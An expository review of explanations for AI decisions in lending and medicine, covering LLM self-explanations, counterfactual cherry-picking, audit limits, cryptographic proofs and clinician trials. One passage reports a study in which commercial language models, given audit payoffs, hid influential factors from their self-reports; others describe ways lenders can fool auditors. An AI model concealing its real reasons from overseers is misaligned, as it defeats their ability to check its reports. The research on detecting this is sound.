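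They also replaced each explanation with one from another model that had made the same decision but belonged to a different family. The replacements were slightly worse, even when they came from a stronger model.

| Deciding models | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
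| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that self-explanation has a consistent advantage across all five families. But a model that saw only the decider's input and answer provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. Most of these explanations' usefulness therefore seems to come from a good guess at what any capable model would consider relevant. A regulator gains little by having a second language model read the file and explain the decision, and the deciding model's own account is only slightly better evidence of what it did.

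An auditor can get firmer evidence by calculating attributions for the language model itself. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) calculated SHAP values for three small models that predicted loan repayment and bankruptcy, and compared the values with the models' own explanations. This gives the auditor something to check the explanations against, though these SHAP values have the same uncertainties as any others.

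### Training models to explain themselves

The advantage of self-explanation grows considerably when developers train for it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether and how the answer changed. They trained models to predict these results. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the result exactly 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a trained Llama model of similar size and 8.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B without this training.

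The successful explainer started as a copy of the deciding model, which Li and colleagues kept fixed while they trained the explainer. The two models were therefore separate, but their shared origin suggests that a lender wanting a language model as explainer should start from the deciding model rather than buy a more capable one. The low score without training also suggests that a model has to learn to report its reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on constructed explanations made models' explanations more faithful in most settings, whereas training them to classify correctly often barely helped.

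If one model has to do both jobs, learning to explain can change how it decides, leaving it with explanations of its former behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, dealt with this by adding a second term to the training objective:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation *e* in reply to a question *q* about its behaviour. The second penalises it for answering ordinary inputs *x* differently from the original model *p*<sub>0</sub>. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. Where it did, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79 and 82 per cent of the time on two tests of whether the model gives in to its user, but only 63 per cent on a third test, which asked whether a user's stated role affected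 the model's willingness to help. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. A lender that updated its model would have to test the explanations again, even if it had trained the model to explain itself well the first time.

In both experiments, the correct explanations came from removing part of the input and running the model again. A lender can run the same test on any refusal, so the trained explainer is mainly useful as a quick screen when there are too many factors to test one by one. Li and colleagues say that its accounts "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios". The questions also named the factor, asking what would happen without a particular hint or role, so an applicant would learn that religion had changed the decision only if somebody asked about it.

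## Can an auditor catch an explanation that hides the real reason?

A lender usually chooses which questions its explainer answers. An accurate answer might incriminate the lender, because the applicant could use it in a complaint or lawsuit. A lender with something to hide therefore has good reason to prefer an explainer that fails to detect it.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base their case against separate explanations on this conflict of interest. They accept that explainers are useful where everyone wants the same thing. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, and developers looking for faults in their own model have no reason to deceive themselves. But a bank and an applicant it has refused want different things, and they may never deal again, so the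 bank loses little if its explanation later turns out to be false.

### Many explanations for one decision

The bank has many explanations to choose from. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Reputable attribution methods also disagree, and most have settings that change their results. The bank can also influence its explanations by choosing which model makes the decisions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a collection of decision trees agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but they could produce different attributions for a patient even when their predictions matched. On the German data, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another.

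A bank can do all of this while following accepted methods. Researchers have also shown that a firm can make its explanations look innocent when its decisions are not.

Several explanations of one refusal can be correct, but many others are false. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no "unique, true reason" for its decision, so the applicant has no definite explanation to contest. Yet a letter that attributes the refusal to an input the model never used is wrong under any method. If changing only an applicant's sex would turn her refusal into an approval, that is a fact about the model whichever explainer the bank uses. A letter that is true but omits this fact is a harder case.

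### Picking the convenient counterfactual

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few things as possible, and by that rule he should have given her the explanation about her sex.

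To define cherry-picking, Hinns and colleagues start from the explanation specification, which for counterfactuals covers the models, the search methods and the rule for ranking the results. Let *E*(*x*) be all the explanations that the specification can produce for applicant *x*, and let *u* be the ranking rule. An explanation *e* is *cherry-picked* if the specification could have produced a better one:

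$$\exists\, e'\in E(x):\quad u(x,e')>u(x,e)$$

A fixed rule settles ties. The definition assumes that the lender chose *u* before it saw the results. If it chooses afterwards, it can often find a respectable rule that favours the explanation it wants. Hinns and colleagues show this with a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. These are two of the profiles that the model would accept:

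| Accepted profile | Inputs changed | Distance from her own profile |
|---|---|---|
| Male, earning €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Permanent contract, earning €26,000, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender should report the profile that reveals the effect of sex if it ranks profiles by number of changes, but the other profile ranks slightly higher by distance, which is an equally standard rule. A lender could look at both, send the one that doesn't reveal the effect of sex, and tell the auditor that it always ranks by distance. The auditor could then rerun the stated procedure and get the same explanation as in the letter.

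### How often an auditor would notice

Hinns and colleagues tested whether cherry-picked explanations can be detected, using census data and a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. Their explainer, DiCE, changes inputs at random until the prediction flips. In the cherry-picked version, the explanations included no changes to sex, relationship or marital status.

| What the auditor has | Check | Result |
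|---|---|---|
| Full specification, ranking by distance | Rerun 10 cases | Some explanations were not the best available, so the auditor caught the cherry-picking |
| Full specification, ranking by number of changes | Rerun 10 cases | No discrepancy |
| Full specification, ranking by number of changes | Rerun 100 cases | 8 discrepancies |
| Part of the specification, without the random starting points | Compare average number of changes in 100 pairs of runs | The cherry-picked run looked better in 25 pairs |
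| Explanations only | No general test | Detection is infeasible in almost all realistic settings |

If 8 per cent of cases would expose the lender, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43 per cent chance of finding none of them. Checking 50 cases cuts that chance to about 2 per cent. Counting changes is a poor way to catch this lender because many explanations tie, so the lender can usually find a harmless one that ranks as high as the one it wants to hide.

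If the auditor doesn't have the random starting points, the normal variation between honest runs hides cherry-picking. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so each starting point can lead to a different explanation, and the differences between honest runs were often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. Forbidding some changes can even improve the results, because it steers a quick search away from changes that achieve nothing. Cherry-picked explanations may therefore be shorter or more realistic than honest ones, the opposite of what an auditor might expect.

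An misleading explanation is probably easier to catch than these results suggest if the lender uses the attribution method that Nair and colleagues proposed for credit refusals. That method uses no random numbers, so an auditor with the specification should get the same figures as the lender. The lender can then influence the figures mainly by choosing the reference profile and how to group the inputs, and the auditor can see both choices.

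Even an exact match shows only that the stated procedure produces the explanation, not how many other procedures the lender tried first. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding a single explanation that is better under the lender's own rule, but cannot rule it out with any number of successful reruns.

### What the letters alone can show

Applicants, journalists and campaign groups usually have only the letters. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare them to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who refuses people because of their skin colour will blame something else, such as their shoes. The person can check that they are wearing those shoes, but not whether the shoes mattered. Campaigners expose such bouncers by sending several people who differ only in skin colour. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that one explanation from a remote system can't establish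 that the system didn't discriminate. They also found that several requests might reveal an inconsistency, but that the chance of spotting one is low in practical settings.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters an auditor would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around the applicant. A letter might in effect claim that the model refuses nearly everyone with high card utilisation and a short credit history. The auditor receives a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation for each, but can't run the model or choose whom to ask about. The aim is to estimate how many of the explanations are bad:

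$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x}\Bigl[\ \Pr_{x'}\bigl[\,g_x(x')\neq f(x')\ \big|\ x'\in R_x\,\bigr]\ \ge\ \gamma\ \Bigr]$$

Here *f* is the deciding model, *R<sub>x</sub>* is the region around applicant *x*, and *g<sub>x</sub>* is the rule offered for that region. The inner probability is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. The whole expression is the share of applicants whose rule is wrong at least as often as the auditor's limit γ.

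The only way to test a rule is to see how the model treated other people in its region. If the region contains one applicant in 100,000, an auditor with 100,000 letters can expect to find about one such person. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever way of pooling weak evidence from many regions gets round this in general. For some models and explainers, any auditor will misjudge the explanations at least a third of the time unless the number of letters exceeds

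$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are constants. When ε is small, the number grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give an auditing method whose needs grow at the same rate. The constants are too loose for the formula to give a useful figure for a real lender, but it does show that explanations become harder to audit as they become more specific to the individual.

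More inputs can make the regions tiny. In an artificial example with *d* inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a straight-line explanation for certain people must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−*d*) of the population. That limit is one person in 19,683 with ten inputs and less than one in a billion with 20.

They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations from decisions and explanations alone, which is a stronger claim than their theorems support. But they acknowledge that rules covering large regions can be auditable when the data form a table with few inputs, as in a traditional scorecard. Their framework also leaves out Shapley values, which don't come with a region. A lender's public statements can sometimes help an auditor too. Hinns and colleagues point out that a linear model can't favour higher incomes for one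 sex and lower incomes for the other. If a lender's letters implied that its model did this, its claim to use a linear scorecard would be false.

An applicant who sees only her own letter can't compare her case with anyone else's. She can check whether the letter's facts about her are true, but not whether the model relied on them. Following the advice may not reveal this either. In the example, Alice got a raise, applied again two years later and got her loan. Everything Bob had told her turned out to be right, but she still didn't know that her sex had counted against her.

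### Letting the auditor use the model

Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can run the deciding model should ignore the lender's explanations. To find out whether sex affects the outcome, she can change it in a few thousand files and count how many decisions flip. This test would have exposed Bob, however carefully he chose his counterfactuals.

This is the right way to look for discrimination, but the letters still matter. US law requires the reasons in them to be accurate, so an examiner has to compare them with the model. Explanations can also help an examiner decide what to test. In the *XAudit* (2022) experiments, explanations significantly reduced the average number of questions an auditor had to ask a model. However, the study did not establish what happens when the explanations are wrong, which an auditor of a dishonest lender would need to know.

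Deeper access seems to matter most when the firm may be cheating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that seeing more of a model's internal activity improved other audits only marginally but was much more important for detecting manipulation. A developer can easily alter an output, but faking all the internal activity that leads to it is harder. An auditor with the whole neural network can also use the method in *Verified SHAP* (2026) to calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds on its exact SHAP values and check whether the lender's estimates fall outside them.

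It also helps if the regulator, rather than the lender, chooses what to explain. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) simulated a lender that trained a tree-based model on more than 500 inputs from over 200,000 borrowers. The regulator wanted similar approval rates across groups but could see only a summary of the model based on a few inputs.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
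|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.5 points |
| Use a very simple model | 3.5 points |
| Constrain a summary that describes the model best overall | 0.9 points |
| Constrain a summary built from the inputs most related to group differences | Close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting default, so this is evidence against requiring every lender to use one. But Blattner and colleagues assumed that the regulator's summary described the model accurately and that the regulator already knew which conflict to look for. Their result is about average approval rates, so it doesn't show that any particular applicant would get a letter stating the real reason for the decision.

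### Which factors to check

An auditor with limited time might test only the reasons that a lender's letters mention, which would reward the lender for leaving out the worst ones. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for language models that report how much each factor influenced their answers. Each test of a factor is slightly noisy, so even an honest report loses marks when the auditor checks it. A report that calls no factor important avoids the checks altogether. When Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial models, changing the audit rule almost always switched the models between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully.

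The remedy is to choose some of the tests without looking at the report:

$$\sigma_j=\alpha\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

Here σ<sub>*j*</sub> is the chance that the auditor tests factor *j*, *k* is the number of tests, *m* is the number of factors, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the importance that the report gives factor *j*, and α is the share of tests set aside. Suppose the auditor can run four tests on a decision with 20 factors and sets aside a tenth of the tests. The auditor then has a 2 per cent chance of testing a factor that the report leaves out of any one letter, but would test it about 20 times over 1,000 letters.

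Zhang and colleagues show that a small share of such tests makes honesty a better strategy than reporting nothing. If examiners looked only at the reasons a lender gave, the lender would have much the same incentive as a language model maximising a score.

### Fixing the specification in advance

Hinns and colleagues think regulators should spend less effort on detecting cherry-picking and more on removing the opportunity for it. The lender would declare its full specification, including any random starting points and how long the search may run. If the method has to use random numbers, a policy would set the starting points or require the lender to combine the results from several of them. If Bob had registered his preference for fewer changes before Alice applied, he couldn't have switched to distance after seeing her results.

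The same precaution is useful for the deciding model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an auditor with the code and training data still can't tell whether a firm picked its model from many equally accurate ones to get a particular result. It also concludes that a search plan registered in advance can reveal this.

Registration doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the lender writes the specification, because it could try dozens on last year's applicants and register the one that produces the least embarrassing letters. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend shared standards for each sector, with banking as an example. A standard explainer would still miss things, but the lender would not have chosen what it missed. Shared standards also answer much of Bordt and colleagues' objection that no explainer is uniquely correct. Accountants have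 more than one defensible way to value a company's inventory, and the usual solution is to stop the company from changing methods whenever another would look better.

### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

Lenders often refuse to show outsiders their models, which they regard as trade secrets. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let an applicant check an explanation while the model stays secret. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from its model that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the lender from substituting another one later. The lender then uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that it carried out a calculation correctly on the committed model, without revealing that model.

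The explainer is LIME, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The lender commits to the numbers inside its model and to a secret random number. It also commits to the explainer's settings or publishes them. The general design of the model is public.
2. The applicant sends her file and a random number of her own.
3. The lender combines the two random numbers to generate the altered copies of her file that LIME needs, so it can't keep trying new copies until it likes the explanation.
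4. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof, which the applicant's software checks.

Such proofs are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating the whole calculation inside the proof. For example, they verify that the fit of LIME's simple model is close enough to the best possible fit, instead of fitting the model again. On a server with 64 processors, standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, and the proof was 13 kilobytes. At that speed, a lender that refused 100,000 people a year could produce all the proofs on one server in about 104 days.

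They also tried a version that looks for a nearby file with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but it costs more:

| | Standard LIME | LIME near the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

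Yadav and colleagues tested only very small models. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, their forests had five or six trees, and no dataset had more than 23 inputs. They did not test anything like a commercial model with several hundred trees. A lender whose model is as small as the ones they tested might do as well with an interpretable model, and would then not need the cryptography.

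### What the proof leaves open

A valid cryptographic proof shows that the lender ran the stated explainer, with the stated settings, on the model it had committed to, but not that the explainer works well. A lender could have produced such a proof even for the LIME reasons that Blattner and Spiess found barely better than chance on complex models.

The proof doesn't cover how the lender built the model, either. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could commit to a model that makes biased decisions but yields harmless explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the lender trained the model, a technique other researchers are developing. The proof also can't show that a loan officer followed the score, or that the letter described the result accurately.

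Certificates for other properties of secret models, such as accuracy and fairness, have a similar weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The mathematics was sound, but a certificate that held for the audit data could be false for the people the model was later used to assess. In one experiment, a model passed with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data but got less than 30 per cent right on new cases from the same population. The paper proposes that auditors use test data that is independent of the model and its training data.

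The commitment may be more useful to an auditor than the proof about LIME. It ties the lender to one model, so an auditor with access can check that the model being tested is the one that refused the applicant. A person still needs to review the settings, because a lender could commit in advance to a counterfactual search that never changes sex or marital status, and a similar proof would confirm that it had followed that rule for every applicant.

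## Do explanations help applicants and clinicians?

An audit can establish that an explanation is accurate, but an accurate explanation can still fail to give people what they want from it. A clinician wants to notice when the software is wrong. A refused applicant wants to know how to get accepted next time, or how to show that the refusal was a mistake.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each assessed two patients without a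 model's advice and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The advice changed that as follows:

| Source of the advice | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
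|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the bad advice.

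The heatmaps did contain evidence of the fault. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To catch the error, a clinician had to realise that the model was using bone density, that bone density indicated the patient's age, and that age was a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia.

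Other studies have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. These counts give small studies the same weight as large ones, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

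Heatmaps and similar displays have a particularly weak record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing a model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction raised it only to 88.5 per cent, an insignificant change. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), heatmaps led physicians to more false diagnoses than any other format, though each physician saw only one piece of wrong advice per format.

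Written reasoning did better in a trial with 101 US radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, and some of the radiologists received advice from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

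Part of that advantage may come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which the versions of the advice were all right or all wrong. That restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

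Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists resist GPT-4's mistakes either. When its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain version. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, they followed a wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time.

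### Trusting good and bad advice alike

Explanations can raise readers' average accuracy without helping them spot errors. Readers who defer more often to a system that is usually right will be right more often themselves, but they will also accept more of its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with a system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations improved their accuracy by making them follow the system more, whether or not it was right. They also followed it more when they saw that its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, although the researchers had chosen cases so that the system was no more likely to be right when the two agreed.

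Physicians showed a similar pattern in Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In this study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. How they used the advice depended on whether they thought at least one source supported it:

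| Situation | No source seemed to support the advice | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the right answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the advice, so the cases that seemed to have support may also have been more confusing. Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the model was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support, and 65.8 per cent otherwise. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's exemption for software whose basis a professional can independently review. These physicians reviewed the sources, and they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

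Explanations may work better when readers can check them against something they know. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists find local errors by checking individual lesions but didn't help them evaluate the system's overall classification of the cancer. Checking also takes expertise. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts tended to trust a model's skin diagnoses even when the diagnoses were wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes. A loan applicant falls between these groups, because she knows her own finances but not how the lender assesses them.

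### True reasons that don't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to exclude it. The language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high, which was true, and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

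Arunkumar tested how often this happens by having 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules. Three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the others controlled access to computer systems. In the main test, each model received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote a short explanation. Because the rules are exact, software could check whether changing the facts that an explanation named could reverse the refusal:

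$$\mathrm{RV}(e)=1\iff \exists\,y:\ y_{F\setminus\Delta}=x_{F\setminus\Delta}\ \text{ and }\ D(y)=\text{allow}$$

Here *x* is the original request, *D* is the decision, *F* is the full set of facts, and Δ is the set of facts that explanation *e* names, excluding what the person is asking for. The explanation has *recourse validity* if some request *y* that differs from *x* only in those named facts would succeed. If several independent rules each exclude the applicant, the explanation must name at least one fact from each rule.

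For refusals with several reasons, the rates varied widely by model:

| Models | Explanations with recourse validity |
|---|---|
| Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Leading commercial models | 92–99% |

Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent. But even the commercial models averaged only 84 per cent when a request failed for four or more independent reasons.

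Checking whether the reasons were true did not identify the explanations that failed to help. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason, 37 per cent would still have left a person who acted on them refused. Language models acting as judges rated most explanations as correct, whether or not they would help. When Arunkumar asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of them, GPT-6 Luna, separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly.

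The models' advice worked less often than these rates suggest, because an explanation counts as valid on the recourse measure if any change to the facts it names would work, even a change it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also asked 13 models to address the person directly, then applied exactly the changes they proposed. With those changes, the person's request succeeded in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

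The test cases were synthetic, so these figures aren't estimates of how many real refusals come with bad advice. Credit scores work differently from eligibility rules, but Blattner and Spiess's tests also found that correcting all four named inputs rarely got applicants accepted.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan drew attention to the hidden assumptions behind such explanations in 2020. Arunkumar cites them for the point that reason codes rest on the assumption that a person can act on one reason at a time. That assumption fails when there is a second ground for refusal, or when acting on one reason worsens another, as when an applicant changes jobs to raise her income and loses her record of steady employment. In the three benefit systems, applicants could do nothing to reverse between 45 and 86 per cent of the possible refusals that had several reasons.

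Asking for every applicable rule raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent. Giving three smaller models a complete list of the reasons, calculated from the rules, raised their average to 95 per cent.

Longer explanations conflict with the US credit commentary's advice against giving more than four reasons. When Arunkumar's requests failed for at least four independent reasons, reversing the refusal took 4.5 changes on average. A lender could keep its letter short and still warn the applicant that correcting the listed items might not be enough.

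### Showing that a refusal was wrong

Advice about reapplying presupposes that the refusal was correct, but an applicant who contests the refusal believes the lender should have accepted her as she was. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to change its decision.

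Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways in which refusing a loan can be wrong. The applicant might in fact have repaid it, which nobody can know at the time. Or, given the facts the model had, her true probability of repaying might have been above the lender's cut-off while the model's estimate was below it. They argue that common explanations can't establish either kind of error.

Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have accepted someone almost identical to an applicant it refused. If the two people ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the acceptance rather than the refusal.

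LIME provides even weaker evidence. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, although larger loans are riskier. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for some applications similar to hers. But correcting them might only raise her estimated probability of repaying from 40 to 45 per cent, which would still be too low if the cut-off is 80 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that Shapley values would do better, because these depend heavily on the model's scores for applications very different from hers.

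An error in the data gives the applicant better evidence. If she can prove that a record is false, and the model would accept her corrected file, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To show this, she needs to see the data the lender used and run the model again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also calls counterfactuals an inefficient way to find data errors, and proposes letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The applicant could also submit facts that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job, but a person would then have to decide how much those facts mattered.

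Freiesleben and colleagues also want lenders to disclose how far equally good models disagree about an applicant. Lenders make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce different decisions. If the lender's training procedure could have produced many such models, the chance that it misjudges her is at least

$$\theta=\min\{\text{share of models that accept her},\ \text{share that refuse her}\}$$

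Suppose 30 models out of 100 would accept her and 70 would refuse. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of misjudging her. This gives the lender good reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that she should have been accepted, because the 70 may be right.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence, since Article 22 lets them contest fully automated decisions and give their point of view. Supplying the evidence would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets.

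Their case against explanations is convincing for mistakes about whether someone will repay, but they deliberately set aside ethical objections such as discrimination, which an accurate attribution can help prove. Applicants can also use an explanation to find out which record to check. The corrected record and a second run of the model can then provide the proof.

### Measuring whether readers decide better

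Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves its reader's decisions. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the facts the reader is unsure about, and a score for each combination. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and not doing one scores 0.5.

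Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knew nothing else should leave everyone alone, for a score of 0.5. Now suppose the patients' records divide them into two equal groups, in which 70 per cent and 10 per cent have the disease. An ideal doctor would do biopsies only in the first group and score 0.6 on average. In general, the best possible score with information *v* is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

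where *a* is the action, *s* is the truth and *u* is the score. Guo and colleagues use such scores to define three values. The table assumes that real doctors score 0.52 without the explanation and 0.55 with it, and that an ideal reader who saw only the doctors' unaided decisions could score 0.54.

| Value | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal reader with the full record, against ideal reader with no information about the patient | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
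| Human-complementary | Ideal reader with the full record, against ideal reader who sees only the doctors' unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | Real doctors with the explanation, against real doctors without it | 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03 |

Researchers can use the theoretical value to check, before recruiting anyone, whether better use of the record could improve decisions at all. The human-complementary value measures how much of that improvement doctors are still missing. Only the behavioural value shows whether the explanation helps, and measuring it requires an experiment.

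Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal reader who already has the file and the model's output, because software calculates the explanation from those. Explanations can help only readers who would otherwise miss something. Most doctors miss things some of the time, and a refused applicant is much more likely to, since she has only her own file and doesn't know how the lender scores others.

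They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, heatmaps of the influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with the information the explanation gave about the model. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points.

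### Should rules require proof of benefit?

The random heatmaps might have passed a rule that required only proof of benefit. A lender might also pass by sending every rejected applicant the same sensible advice about paying bills on time, whatever the real reason for the refusal. Letters to applicants therefore have to be faithful to the real reason, even if they are shown to help.

An applicant's right to the real reason also shouldn't depend on proof that most readers benefit, because a letter that reveals even one false record is useful. A lender shouldn't be able to stop giving reasons by showing that few people use them.

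A regulator could still require lenders to test whether their reasons are useful. The lender would rerun the deciding model with the named factors corrected, and tell the applicant if the application would still have been denied. Lenders could do this with the model they already have, without recruiting volunteers. The test would not show whether applicants understand their letters, which neither Arunkumar nor Freiesleben and colleagues tested on real borrowers.

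In medicine, the case for requiring proof of benefit is stronger when a manufacturer presents an explanation as a safeguard against the model's errors, because that is a claim about what clinicians will do, and a trial can test it. Critics who want to regulate test results should have no objection, since the explanation would be part of the product being tested. The trial would have to include wrong advice and report separately how often clinicians rejected it and how often they accepted correct advice. If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only their ordinary model, the heatmaps would have looked slightly helpful.

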